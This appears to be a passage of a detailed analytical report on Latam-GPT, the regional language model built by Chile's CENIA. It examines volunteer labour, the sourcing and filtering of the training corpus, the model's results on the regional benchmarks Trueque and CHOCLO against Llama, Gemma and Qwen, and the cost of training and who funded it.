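Levy Daniel's question about how long people will keep donating their time matters more for some of the four groups than for others. A university can lend a lawyer or a philosopher for a few hours a month, but training runs, data pipelines and repairs need people who are available when something breaks. Within weeks of the release, a member of the project took part in a Hugging Face discussion about a bug that made the model repeat the word "assistant" in a loop.

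She also asks whether building a model is the best use of these people's time. She suggests the consortium could instead keep improving the corpus and press the large AI companies to use it. That would make the pretraining group's work unnecessary and avoid the forgetting described above. The consortium would still depend on volunteers, because collecting text, cleaning it and clearing the rights to it also take a great deal of labour.

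CENIA has not published which contributors it pays, or how much. It has also given little individual credit for version 1.0. The model card's recommended citation lists only the "LatamGPT Team", and its acknowledgements refer to technical teams, institutions and communities in general terms. This matters to academics, whose careers depend partly on being named as authors. CENIA planned a joint paper on data governance and the benchmarks, and either that paper or the technical report could still name individual contributors.

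CENIA's people have mostly offered experience. Carlos Aspillaga, an engineer at the centre, told Context that the project "lets us start building our own know-how". Soto has compared Latin American academics without access to large models to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. For a doctoral student, a few months on a 70-billion-parameter training run may well be worth more than a small fee, since hardly anyone else in the region could offer it.

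The number of people who got that experience is much less certain. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, writes that "hundreds of technologists and data scientists" received practical training, but does not describe any courses or how the participants were counted. He puts the number of collaborators at more than 200, so "hundreds" may mean everyone who took part. His claim that the project created computing infrastructure for AI research in several countries is harder to accept, because the first version depended on rented servers and the centre at Tarapacá was still unfinished.

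Rivero doubts that the commitment will last. He recalls the fibre-optic network that the South American union UNASUR announced in 2009 to reduce the region's dependence on internet routes through the United States. Governments disagreed, money ran short, and nobody built it. Latam-GPT has got further, since it has a working model, but its newest agreement does not solve the problem of unpaid work. According to TeleSemana, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will help with the technical plan and with projects at universities and research centres, while the US$250,000 comes as cloud credits, which cannot be spent on salaries.

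## How partner institutions supplied the training text

By 2025, partner institutions had given CENIA more than 900 gigabytes of text, or about 200 billion tokens. According to *ILIA 2025*, the original goal was 100 gigabytes. The partners' text was less than a twentieth of what the project had collected, and most of the rest came from the web. The team trained Latam-GPT on a much smaller selection of the collected text, the 297 billion tokens of the LatamGPT Corpus 1.0. CENIA has not published how much of that selection came from partners.

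### Agreements and permissions

CENIA asked universities, libraries, ministries and foundations for their texts, whereas developers of large models usually copy text from the web without asking. García's team negotiated the agreements.

*ILIA 2025* describes legal rules on privacy, ownership and the use of donated data, which the team wrote with international guidance. CENIA does not appear to have published those rules or a sample contract, so it is unclear whether a library agreed to the use of its text in one model or in all later versions, whether it can withdraw the text, and whether CENIA may pass the text on to others.

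These agreements may not be enough to permit training, because a library that owns a copy of a book does not usually own the right to reproduce it. Copyright exceptions in some countries could cover training, but Díaz, the lawyer who advises the project, says the region has few. She gives Cuba's law as an example.

The best-known examples of regional text are the Buenos Aires court decisions, Peruvian library records and Colombian textbooks that Brookings listed. La Nación had published almost the same list two months earlier, but it named Lima and Bogotá instead of Peru and Colombia. The case study in *ILIA 2025* mentions none of the three examples, so the list is plausible but poorly documented.

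Each of these sources would raise a different problem. Court decisions are generally public, but they are full of names, addresses and medical details. A textbook contains little personal information, but somebody owns the copyright. A library record is normally a catalogue entry with a title, an author and a few subject headings, so even a million of them would add little text. (The writers may have meant digitised books.)

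### From the archive to the corpus

The table follows a document after its owner has agreed to share it.

| Step | What is known | What is not documented |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Partners supplied text to CENIA | File formats, how partners sent them, and who turned scanned pages into text |
| Cleaning | Data Observatory, CENIA and Amazon Web Services built the systems | The rules, and how much text they removed |
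| Removing duplicates | The project filtered out repeated text | The method, and the share removed |
| Removing personal data | A team with specialists in ethics and digital rights deleted or altered identifying details | How many details the process missed |
| Sorting | The data group labelled text by country and subject | The amount of text under each label |
| Quality filtering | The project built two scoring tools | The cut-off scores, and which texts each tool rated |

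Developers remove duplicates because a model that sees the same passage hundreds of times tends to memorise it, and the repeats waste computing time. They usually find exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each text and comparing the codes. For near copies, such as a news agency story that 50 newspapers ran with small changes, they count how many short word sequences two texts share. The project probably used similar methods.

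Personal data is harder to filter because a name can be private information or something the model should learn. Deleting every name from a Buenos Aires ruling would protect the witnesses but also remove the judges and presidents. The software has to tell them apart, and it will sometimes fail across hundreds of billions of tokens. *ILIA 2025* describes the process as "rigorous", but this is hard to assess because CENIA has given no error rate.

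The model card lists about 17 subject labels, including food, mythology, flora and fauna, sport, politics, medicine and Indigenous peoples, but does not give the amount of text under each. With labels for country and subject, the team could see, for example, if it had plenty of text on Mexican politics but almost none on Paraguayan cooking, and look for more of the latter.

### Two tools for judging quality

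The first scoring tool built for Latam-GPT rated web pages. The project's dataset *red_pajama_es_hq* is a filtered Spanish portion of RedPajama, an open collection of web text. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, the team had Llama 3.1 70B grade the educational quality of 550,000 samples, then used the grades to train a much smaller model to give scores from 0 to 5. The smaller model needed little enough compute to run on the entire collection, and the team kept the high-scoring part.

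This method is common and works well for finding clear, informative prose. Its drawback for this project is that a page of Chilean slang, a recipe or an argument about football may be full of regional knowledge and still score low for educational value. The scores also came from Meta's model, whose gaps the new text was supposed to fill.

The second tool is Wayra, the perplexity estimator. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

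perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Garbled text from a bad scan has a much higher perplexity.

Calculating this with a full language model is slow. *WayraPPL*, the paper on the tool, describes a faster method called distillation. The researchers used a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters as the "teacher" and trained a 55-million-parameter "student" to estimate the teacher's scores directly. The two models rank texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be identical. The student needs 2 gigabytes of memory instead of 8, and rates 100 million documents in 0.94 days instead of 10.3.

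At that speed, Wayra could rate a billion documents, the number Data Observatory says it processed, in under ten days, while the teacher would take more than three months. Latam-GPT's *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M*, a page about the released tool, lists a rate of more than 50,000 samples a second, about 40 times the rate in the paper. The samples may be much shorter than the documents, or the optimised version may be faster.

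Wayra's intended uses include discarding low-quality documents and ordering the rest by difficulty. In the slides, Flórez mentions only the ordering. The team probably also filtered the corpus with Wayra, but no public document confirms this or gives a cut-off.

A strict cut-off would be risky because regional text can score badly just for being unfamiliar to the teacher model. In the slides, Flórez makes a related point using Zipf's law. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the 10,000th most common word appears about one ten-thousandth as often as the first. Latin American names, places and dialect words rank low in global web text, so a model rarely trains on them. A filter that removed surprising text could remove many of the words that Flórez wanted to add.

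### How much came from partners

In the only published breakdown, García attributed 200 billion of the 4.5 trillion tokens to partners, which is 4.4% of the total. The rest included "web and collaborative data". No published source defines "collaborative data", but it may refer to sources such as Wikipedia.

The 900 gigabytes from partners are about 11% of the eight terabytes of text. Flórez's slides also show Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, in Spanish, Portuguese and English. This contradicts *ILIA 2025*, which contrasts Latam-GPT with models built on "massive web scraping" and credits the partnerships with the eight terabytes. It would be fairer to say that CENIA added an unusually large amount of donated text to the usual web text.

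| Type of text | Published amount | Share of Corpus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Given by partners | About 200 billion tokens in 2025 | Not published; at most 67% on the 2025 figure |
| Web and "collaborative" | About 4.3 trillion tokens in 2025 | Not published |
| Privately held | None | Not published |
| Synthetic | None | Not published |

The 67% figure is based on the assumption that every token from partners survived the cleaning, which is very unlikely. But CENIA signed up many more institutions between García's count and the model's release, so the total from partners may have grown. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), a paper on testing models' knowledge of Latin America, describes only "a significant portion" of the data as coming directly from the region's countries. Araujo's description of the whole corpus as "permissioned" text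 is almost certainly an overstatement.

In the case study, Díaz mentioned another source, saying that "the database" came out "last November" and derived from an existing one with an open licence. She was probably referring to the filtered RedPajama dataset. Using openly licensed data reduces legal risk, as she says, but doesn't remove it, because an open licence on a web collection normally covers the collection, while the rights to each page stay with whoever wrote it.

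bne IntelliNews reported at the launch that the eight terabytes also included private sources and synthetic data made to fill gaps. "Private" could mean company archives or simply partner files that were never online. Flórez says that much of the partners' material does not exist on the public web, which makes the second reading reasonable.

His slides propose targeted collection and synthetic text, which is text written by another model, as remedies for rare regional vocabulary. Synthetic text can help if the model rewrites a reliable source, for instance by turning a museum's description of a festival into questions and answers. If the model writes without a source, it will reproduce the gaps and errors that the project is trying to fix. The last phase of pretraining is a likely place for synthetic text, because the plan for that phase included question-and-answer material.

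### Eight terabytes and 297 billion tokens

Reports on Latam-GPT often give the size of its training text as "more than eight terabytes", far more than 297 billion tokens would fill. A token of Spanish averages about four characters, according to García, and most characters take one byte:

297 billion tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 1.2 trillion bytes, or 1.2 terabytes

Accented letters take two bytes, so the true figure may be slightly higher. García's figures for partner text, 900 gigabytes and 200 billion tokens, give 4.5 bytes per token, which would make the corpus 1.3 terabytes. For the corpus to include all eight terabytes, each token would have to average about 27 bytes, or several words. At least 80% of the eight terabytes must therefore be missing from the corpus, and SpaceDaily, which carried AFP's launch report, was wrong to write that the model "has been trained on" all of it.

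CENIA has not explained the difference. The most likely reason is that the team had decided on the size in advance. The target for version 1.0 was 300 billion tokens, which *ILIA 2025* compares with the amount used for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The corpus came to 297 billion, which suggests that the team selected text to fit the target. Removing duplicates and poor text must also have shrunk the collection, but cleaning alone is unlikely to have brought it so close to 300 billion.

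The eight-terabyte figure may also come from an earlier plan. At four bytes a token, eight terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens, the amount Flórez used in his estimate for training a model from scratch. The Buenos Aires Times reported the same figure in February 2025, and it has not changed since, although the number of partners has more than doubled. García's 4.5 trillion tokens would take up about 18 terabytes, so the collection had apparently passed eight terabytes by the time she spoke.

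In October 2026, TeleSemana reported "more than 300 billion" tokens, which is probably the same corpus rounded up. In 2025, Context reported only 70 billion tokens for the first version, which could have been an early count or a mix-up with the model's 70 billion parameters.

### The balance between countries

WIRED's 2025 interview with Soto included document counts for five countries. Rivero gives a total of 2.6 million documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain. The table compares the counts with approximate populations.

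| Country | Documents | Share of total | Documents per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 685,000 | 26% | 3.2 |
| Mexico | 385,000 | 15% | 2.9 |
| Spain | 325,000 | 12% | 6.6 |
| Colombia | 220,000 | 8% | 4.2 |
| Argentina | 210,000 | 8% | 4.6 |
| The other 16 together | about 800,000 | about 30% | about 4 |

Five countries supplied about 70% of the documents, but the distribution is fairly even relative to population. Brazil and Mexico have the fewest documents per person. Together, the two countries supplied 41% of the total, not "the bulk" of it, as Context wrote.

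Spain is the outlier, with about twice as many documents per person as Brazil. This is odd because part of the argument for the project is that existing models learn about Latin America from sources in Spain. The model card does not list Spain among its 20 places. Either the team dropped the Spanish documents before training or it left them off the card because they are not from the region.

An even distribution per person still leaves small countries with little text. Honduras has a twentieth of Brazil's population, but a model needs more than a twentieth as much text to learn its laws, food and history. The 16 remaining countries average about 50,000 documents each. Peru, Chile and Venezuela probably have more than that, so several Central American countries must have far fewer.

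Document counts are also a poor measure of the amount of text, because a catalogue entry and a 400-page textbook each count as one. The 2.6 million documents cannot make up the whole eight terabytes, although Rivero and others imply that they do, because they would then average 3 megabytes each, or about five 300-page books. If they make up only the partners' 900 gigabytes, they average roughly half a book, a believable length for a mixture of theses, rulings and books. The country counts therefore probably describe mainly partner text. They cannot be used to estimate each country's share of the web text, where large countries may dominate much more. No country breakdown of the final corpus is public.

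### Indigenous languages

Version 1.0 supports Spanish, Portuguese and English. The model card lists "Indigenous peoples" as a subject, so the corpus includes text about them, but not necessarily in their languages.

Sources disagree on whether the corpus included Indigenous languages. Brookings wrote that it did and discussed the grammar of Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people of Chile and Argentina. Araujo also lists Indigenous languages in the corpus. But *ILIA 2025* describes their inclusion only as an aim, and Marca Chile wrote at the launch that the project would add them gradually. Beeble, a company blog and a weak source, names Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, among the languages to be added. A few passages in Indigenous languages may have entered with the web text, but there is no evidence that they were deliberately collected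 for version 1.0.

CENIA researchers worked with people on Easter Island to build a translator for Rapa Nui, which has very few fluent speakers. Jackeline Rapu, head of the Rapa Nui Language Academy, told Context that the digital collection supports work to revitalise the language and helps young people reconnect with it. The translator is separate from Latam-GPT, and the text used to build it would not automatically be available for a general model that anyone can download.

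The main obstacle is the shortage of text. A thousand 300-page books in Mapudungun, likely more than exist, would make up about 0.05% of the corpus. The team would have to repeat them many times for the model to learn much, and the model might then memorise them. Wayra would not help choose the text, since it was built for the model's three languages and would probably rate good Mapudungun as noise. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity "will likely take at least a decade", which seems realistic.

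### The unpublished corpus and catalogue

Neither the corpus nor the data catalogue appears to have come out by early December 2026, six months after the model. A late-July copy of the model card still listed both as coming "soon". Outsiders can examine only one large body of training text, the filtered web dataset, which contains none of the partners' archives. Latam-GPT's *red_pajama_es_hq* page lists its size as between 100 million and 1 billion entries.

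CENIA's promises about access have also varied. Flórez's slides list an open training dataset. *ILIA 2025* offers the corpus to researchers, regional developers, universities, public institutions and nonprofits, which could mean that others have to ask or are excluded. Díaz described the broadest access, covering the initial, filtered and refined versions, so that researchers could follow each stage of the work.

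CENIA has good reasons to release the training text slowly. A partner that let CENIA train on its archive may not have agreed to public downloads, and nobody can reliably withdraw a file containing someone's medical history once it is public. These reasons apply much less to the catalogue, because CENIA could give each source's country, size and terms of use without releasing any documents, and could list partners that want to stay anonymous by type only. Developers cannot yet see what the regional data contains, though Araujo argues that it may prove more durable than the model because they could use it to improve any later system.

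## How the model was tested with questions from the region

The project's two benchmarks, Trueque and CHOCLO, are fixed lists of test questions with reference answers. Both are already available for download, unlike the training text. Trueque is based on people's conversations with a chatbot, while software generated CHOCLO's questions from a public database.

Araujo appears to have published the only scores for the released Latam-GPT, from tests he ran in June 2026. Latam-GPT scored slightly higher than Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 70B on the regional questions, but much lower on general reasoning and mathematics.

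### Trueque and the Copuchat conversations

Trueque, Spanish for "barter", began on Copuchat, a public chatbot named after Chilean slang for gossip. The team collected conversations with Latin American users for six months, then cleaned and filtered the questions and answers. According to Flórez's slides, this produced 2,000 pairs. Araujo tested a beta version with 500 pairs. CENIA may be holding the rest back, which would be sensible because other developers can train their models on public questions.

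Collecting questions from real users is a good approach because they ask things that researchers would not think of. But CENIA does not appear to have published how many people used Copuchat or where they lived, and Trueque could lean heavily towards Chile.

According to Levy Daniel, the team built Copuchat on OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs send text to OpenAI's models and get replies, rather than on Latam-GPT. She objected in May 2026 that nobody had mentioned this at the launch. Speakers had also barely mentioned Llama and Amazon's servers, although the project's website covers both in its FAQ. Levy Daniel considers it misleading not to mention foreign technology when the project presents itself as a step towards sovereignty, though she does not think using it is necessarily a problem. CENIA does not seem to have replied publicly.

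The complaint about disclosure is fair, but using OpenAI's model is easy to defend because the team needed a working chatbot before its own model was ready. The team's use of the replies matters more for the benchmark. If it kept some of them as reference answers, Trueque could contain the OpenAI model's mistakes. Araujo describes the questions as human-reviewed, which reduces the risk.

Levy Daniel also describes Copuchat as a tool for collecting training data, while Flórez presents it as the source of a test. It could have been both, but if the same conversations went into fine-tuning and into Trueque, Latam-GPT would have been trained on some of the test's answers. CENIA has not said whether it kept the training and test conversations separate.

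### How the team generated CHOCLO

CHOCLO, named after the word for corn in much of South America, comes from Wikidata, a free database that stores facts in a form that software can read. Each fact links two things. The entry for the novel *Rayuela*, for example, names Julio Cortázar as its author. The team picked popular subjects related to Latin America, connected the facts about them into a network and generated questions from it. The fact about *Rayuela* could become "Who wrote *Rayuela*?" (This example is only an illustration and does not come from CHOCLO.)

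The slides give a total of 200,000 questions, but the version Araujo tested has 104,847. The team may have removed weak questions, or the larger number may include a second language. The questions cover food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures, at three levels of difficulty.

Wikidata made it possible to produce far more questions than people could write by hand. But its facts are already online, so Meta probably trained Llama on many of them, and a fact that exists only in a partner's archive is unlikely to be in CHOCLO. The benchmark could therefore miss much of what the donated text added to the model.

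### Araujo's test

Araujo compared four models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. Besides Latam-GPT, he tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is built on the same base model, and two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

For CHOCLO and Trueque, Araujo used another AI model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. This is more flexible than matching words. For example, an avocado is a "palta" in Chile and an "aguacate" in Mexico, and a program that looked for the exact word would mark one of them wrong. CHOCLO's own scoring method combines a judge with measures of shared words and similar meaning, so Araujo's figures are not official CHOCLO scores.

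He ran the general tests with a widely used open-source program. All the questions were in Spanish. The scores below are percentages, except those for EQ-Bench, which has its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, all levels | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| CHOCLO, easy | – | 59.8 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
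| CHOCLO, intermediate | – | 33.9 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| CHOCLO, hard | – | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Trueque (beta) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (understanding emotions) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

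Gemma's low HeadQA score is almost certainly due to a fault in the test. Araujo ran it three times and got about 21% each time, which is worse than guessing. He ran the other tests once each, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in Gemma and Qwen, so those two models could probably score higher on mathematics and academic questions than the table shows.

On launch day, TVR reported that the model could answer questions representative of each country. The model answered fewer than four in ten CHOCLO questions correctly, a modest result by that standard. Araujo did not break the scores down by country, so they don't show whether the model answers questions about Honduras as accurately as questions about Chile. He also did not test the model in Portuguese.

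The drop in general ability is large, and a real loss is likely because the team had already measured a fall in accuracy during training. But some of the drop may come from how the tests work. In MMLU-ProX, MGSM and EQ-Bench, the model has to write out an answer in a form that the software can recognise. In HeadQA, the one general test where Latam-GPT kept up with Llama, the software normally compares the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of options.

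According to the model card, changing the model's conversation format can make its responses worse or end them in the wrong place. Araujo does not describe his format settings. He also does not say which upload he tested, and CENIA updated the model's page on 8 June, a week after the announcement. A rerun with the settings published would show how much of the 16-point gap on MMLU-ProX comes from lost knowledge and how much from badly formatted answers.

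### Whether 1.9 points is a large gain

Latam-GPT's lead over Llama on CHOCLO is too big to be chance. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With CHOCLO's 104,847 questions, the margin is about 0.4 points, far less than 1.9. The formula treats the questions as independent, so the real margin is somewhat wider if many cover the same subjects. On Trueque's 500 questions, the margin is about 6 points. Latam-GPT's 2.6-point lead there is a difference of 13 questions and could easily be luck, but Gemma's lead of almost 13 points over Latam-GPT could not.

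The gain on CHOCLO may be real, but it is small, at about 2,000 extra correct answers, or 3% of the questions that Llama got wrong. Someone using the two models side by side would hardly notice it. The gain is also small enough that the judge's grading could affect it. If gpt-5.4-mini scores longer answers slightly higher, and one model tends to write them, that alone could move the result by a point or two. Using a second judge, or having people grade a few hundred answers, would be an easy way to check this.

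The comparison does not isolate the effect of the regional text either. Meta and CENIA fine-tuned their models differently, which could account for some of the 1.9 points. In what appears to be an earlier version of the article, Araujo called the Meta model Latam-GPT's "base" and treated the differences as the direct effect of continued pretraining. The later version identifies the Meta model as the Instruct model and makes more cautious claims about causes.

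Model size is a more likely explanation for why Gemma and Qwen do badly on CHOCLO than the one Araujo gives, since a model with 70 billion parameters can store more rare facts than one with 31 billion. Araujo argues that regional knowledge does not come from scale, that the facts "were simply never in their training data", and that the regional corpus supplied them. But Llama, without that corpus, also beats both models easily. It leads Gemma by 6.3 points, compared with Latam-GPT's 8.2.

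CHOCLO also comes from the same project as the model, so the same team decided what text to collect and what to test. The benchmark's subjects closely match the labels on the corpus, which is reasonable for checking whether the training worked but favours the model. Overlap between CHOCLO and the training data would be a worse problem, especially as the plan for the last phase of pretraining included question-and-answer material. Heavy overlap is unlikely because the gain was small, and a model trained on the test questions would normally do much better.

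### Other results

The project has run Trueque itself. Flórez's slides include a chart that appears to compare models of between 20 billion and 1 trillion parameters. One score in the chart is 0.51, but it is unclear which model received it, and the slides do not explain the scoring. Gemma 3 also appears in the chart. It is the generation before the one that beat Latam-GPT in Araujo's test, so even if Latam-GPT outscored Gemma 3, that would not contradict his result.

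The 2026 paper *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* could have provided a more independent test, although two of its nine authors list CENIA as an affiliation. However, the Latam-GPT row in its results table is blank, with a note that scores will follow. The researchers built the test, LatamQA, from Wikipedia articles about the culture of 20 Latin American countries. It has more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions, such as which Mexican state has the memela as a traditional dish (Puebla).

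Every other model did better on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America, by 2 to 10 points when tested in Spanish. This gap is much better evidence for the founders' complaint than anecdotes about Neruda, although the questions about Spain may have been easier. The largest model from the French company Mistral had the smallest gap and scored 85.4% on the questions about Latin America.

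PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on the same questions. The researchers write that it does not outperform medium-sized general models such as Mistral-medium (83.9%) or GPT-4.1-mini (81.5%), though their figures put it slightly ahead of GPT-4.1-mini. Regional specialisation gave it no clear advantage over these models.

### A model or a collection of text

Araujo's results led him to ask whether Latin America needs to train a model at all. In the earlier version of his article, he called a regional model "a multi-million-dollar bet" that leading laboratories could match with a day's computing, a line missing from the later version. The first Latam-GPT model cost far less than that, about US$550,000. His main argument, which does not depend on the price, is that a model made from Llama 3.1 has the limits of a 2024 system and is soon overtaken by new open models,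 while text and test questions last longer.

One way to use the texts with any model is retrieval-augmented generation. The developer stores the texts in a searchable database. When a user asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's parameters stay the same, so it keeps what it learned in training, and the developer can correct a wrong fact by replacing a document. Araujo also suggests lighter fine-tuning and adding regional examples to the model's instructions.

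Levy Daniel reaches a similar conclusion from the policy side, proposing that the consortium press the large companies to train on its corpus. She also points out that access to the data is of little use without the engineers and computers to work with it. That difficulty applies to her own proposal too, since the companies best able to use the corpus are the ones whose dominance the project is meant to reduce.

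Latam-GPT's lead on CHOCLO is weaker evidence of the data's value than Araujo suggests, because training on 297 billion tokens of that data added at most a couple of points. Perhaps the model lost regional facts as well as general ones during training, or the best of the partners' text covers things that are not in Wikidata. Connecting Gemma 4 to the corpus through retrieval and running both benchmarks again would test the data's value directly, but nobody outside the project can do that until CENIA publishes the text.

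In July 2026 the project's Hugging Face account showed 891 downloads for Latam-GPT and 1,980 for Wayra, the small tool for rating text. Those figures fit Araujo's view that the by-products may prove more useful than the model, but they are weak evidence because Wayra runs on an ordinary computer, while Latam-GPT needs several expensive processors.

The case for training a model anyway is mostly about the skills people gain by doing it. Aspillaga, the CENIA engineer, told Context that it was still feasible to adopt and adapt existing techniques, but that it might not be in about five years. Rivero argues that the fair comparison is with a region that only consumes AI made elsewhere, and that the project showed Latin America could develop these skills. By that standard a mediocre score matters less, because the team learned how to prepare text on a huge scale, how to keep a long training run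 going, and how easily a model forgets what it learned earlier.

Soto argues that nobody else will do the work. Rivero reports that Soto told WIRED the region "cannot sit around waiting" for foreign developers to ask what it needs, and that an existing model asked for a classroom example would probably mention George Washington. Rivero replies that large companies could adapt their products to Latin America cheaply whenever they wanted to. Rivero may be right, but Soto doubts that they will want to.

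Flórez is concerned about who controls AI. In his slides, he predicts that by 2030 the owners of AI models will capture the gains in productivity while everyone else pays rent, and he asks who will decide what gets censored, priced out or withdrawn. These are good reasons to avoid depending on a paid service, but weaker reasons to train Latam-GPT in particular, because a government can also download Gemma or Qwen and keep its copy.

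The skills argument is the most convincing of these, and it applies best to a first model. The team would learn less from a second 70-billion-parameter run, so the case for it would depend more on its results. Training and curating are also harder to separate than the debate makes them seem, because finding out whether a collection of text improves a model requires training one on it. Many of the same questions could be answered with an 8-billion-parameter model, though, using roughly a ninth of the computing.

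## What the first model cost and who paid

Launch reports put the cost of Latam-GPT at US$550,000, but the figure was already a year old. Entrepreneur en Español, in *Latam GPT* (2025), gave the same amount on 17 February 2025, when the team was still training the model and planned about 50 billion parameters. The team later moved to a larger model, changed computers and missed two launch dates, so the final cost is unlikely to have been exactly US$550,000. That figure was most likely the budget for the first version, or the money raised for it. CENIA does not appear to have published accounts for the project.

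### How CAF and CENIA shared the US$550,000

Reports also disagree about where the money came from.

| Date | Source | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Entrepreneur en Español | CAF paid "almost half" |
| 2025 | Valverde | CENIA, with additional funding from CAF |
| 10 February 2026 | AFP | "Primarily" CAF and CENIA's own resources |
| 10 February 2026 | Marca Chile | Mainly CAF, plus own resources and institutional agreements |
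| 12 February 2026 | bne IntelliNews | CENIA's budget and CAF |
| March 2026 | Rivero | About US$300,000 from CENIA and US$250,000 from CAF |
| May 2026 | Levy Daniel | CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and Chile's science ministry |

Only Rivero gives an amount for each funder. His two amounts add up to US$550,000, and CAF's share of 45% matches the "almost half" reported a year earlier. Valverde probably misread the same information, because adding CAF's US$250,000 to US$550,000 from CENIA would give a total of US$800,000, which nobody reported. Valverde and Entrepreneur en Español seem to have drawn on the same material, since both say the model has 55 trillion parameters, presumably a mistake for 55 billion.

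Marca Chile's statement that the money came "mainly" from CAF is harder to reconcile with a 45% share. Euronews (2026) uses nearly the same wording, so both outlets probably took it from a press release. The US$300,000 that Rivero credits to CENIA may include the "institutional agreements" that Marca Chile lists separately, which would make CAF the largest single funder even though it paid less than half. Alternatively, CAF may have paid more later. Rivero uses the 2025 count of 33 alliances, so his split could be just as old. The first explanation is simpler because the total never changed. Neither CAF nor CENIA seems to have published the split, so US$250,000 is the best available figure for CAF's contribution, but it is unconfirmed.

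By CAF's standards, this was a very small project. CAF is a development bank that belongs mostly to governments in the region, and it usually finances things like roads and power grids. BNamericas' *CAF unveils investments for telemedicine, submarine cable and AI* mentions US$927 million of investments that the bank had announced in the previous week alone. The same article describes a US$1.5 million project, which CAF approved with a partner fund, to study a network of AI computing centres, starting with Chile and the Dominican Republic. That money pays for studies and is separate from the US$550,000. (The two reports from 2025 call the bank by its old name, Corporación Andina de Fomento, which can make it look like another funder.)

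CENIA's US$300,000 was a much bigger commitment relative to its budget. It equals about an eighth of the centre's base income for 2024, although CENIA presumably spent it over more than one year. Much of it was probably public money, since CENIA relies on its state grant, but the centre has not said which income it used for the model.

### The Inter-American Development Bank and the science ministry

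Levy Daniel names Chile's science ministry as a funder, but the launch reports do not. The state grant may explain the difference. ANID, the agency that awards it, belongs to the ministry, so a writer could reasonably describe the same money as the ministry's or as CENIA's own. The ministry may also have paid for something directly, but no published figure shows this. Its documented role is mostly political, coordinating support from other countries, according to Marca Chile.

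The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), whose largest shareholder is the United States, is a separate institution from CAF. Only Levy Daniel appears to name the IDB as a funder, and she gives no amount. In late 2025, CENIA listed five key partners: CAF, the science ministry, Amazon Web Services, Data Observatory and the University of Tarapacá. The IDB was not among them. It could still have contributed through one of the "institutional agreements", but any contribution was probably small or indirect.

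### What the training run cost

Flórez's slides put the continued pretraining at US$360,000. They also allow only six days for it, which is too short for 128 processors.

The mistake probably arose because Flórez used too high a peak speed for Nvidia's H200 and left no allowance for time lost in moving data between processors. Nvidia lists a peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but this applies only with "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip values set to zero in a fixed pattern and that developers do not normally use to train language models. Without sparsity, the peak is half as high, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵. Dividing the operations in the slides by the higher peak gives 5.8 days for continued pretraining and 38.4 days for training from scratch, close to the six and 39 days in the slides.

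A more realistic estimate divides the run's 1.26 × 10²³ operations by 40% of the lower peak:

1.26 × 10²³ ÷ (0.4 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 88,000 chip-hours

A chip-hour is one processor running for one hour, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. On 128 processors, the run would take about 29 days. At a total of US$360,000, each chip-hour would cost about US$4, a believable price for renting an H200. The six-day version would use only 18,400 chip-hours, at nearly US$20 each.

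Another comparison in the slides supports the 40% assumption. It covers a model with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the same figures as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. That model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The slides list 14 months on 256 H200s for the job, which implies that the chips would run at about 35% of the lower peak. The listed cost is US$13 million, or about US$5 a chip-hour.

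The table shows how much the estimate depends on the price.

| Price per chip-hour | Continued pretraining, 300 billion tokens | From scratch, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| US$2.50 | US$220,000 | US$1.5 million |
| US$4 | US$350,000 | US$2.4 million |
| US$5 | US$440,000 | US$2.9 million |
| US$10 | US$880,000 | US$5.9 million |

These estimates are based on public figures rather than the project's accounts, and they cover a single pass through the text. They leave out the cost of fine-tuning, abandoned runs and tests such as the comparison of learning rates.

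The costs in the slides are not proportional to the computing required. Training from scratch needs 6.7 times as many operations as continuing from Llama, but its listed cost of US$1.2 million is only 3.3 times as high. The number of processors may explain this difference, which is a factor of about two. At US$10 a chip-hour, 128 processors running for 39 days cost US$1.2 million, and 256 running for six days cost about US$370,000. One slide mentions "128/256" processors, so Flórez may have calculated the six days with 128 processors and the price with 256.

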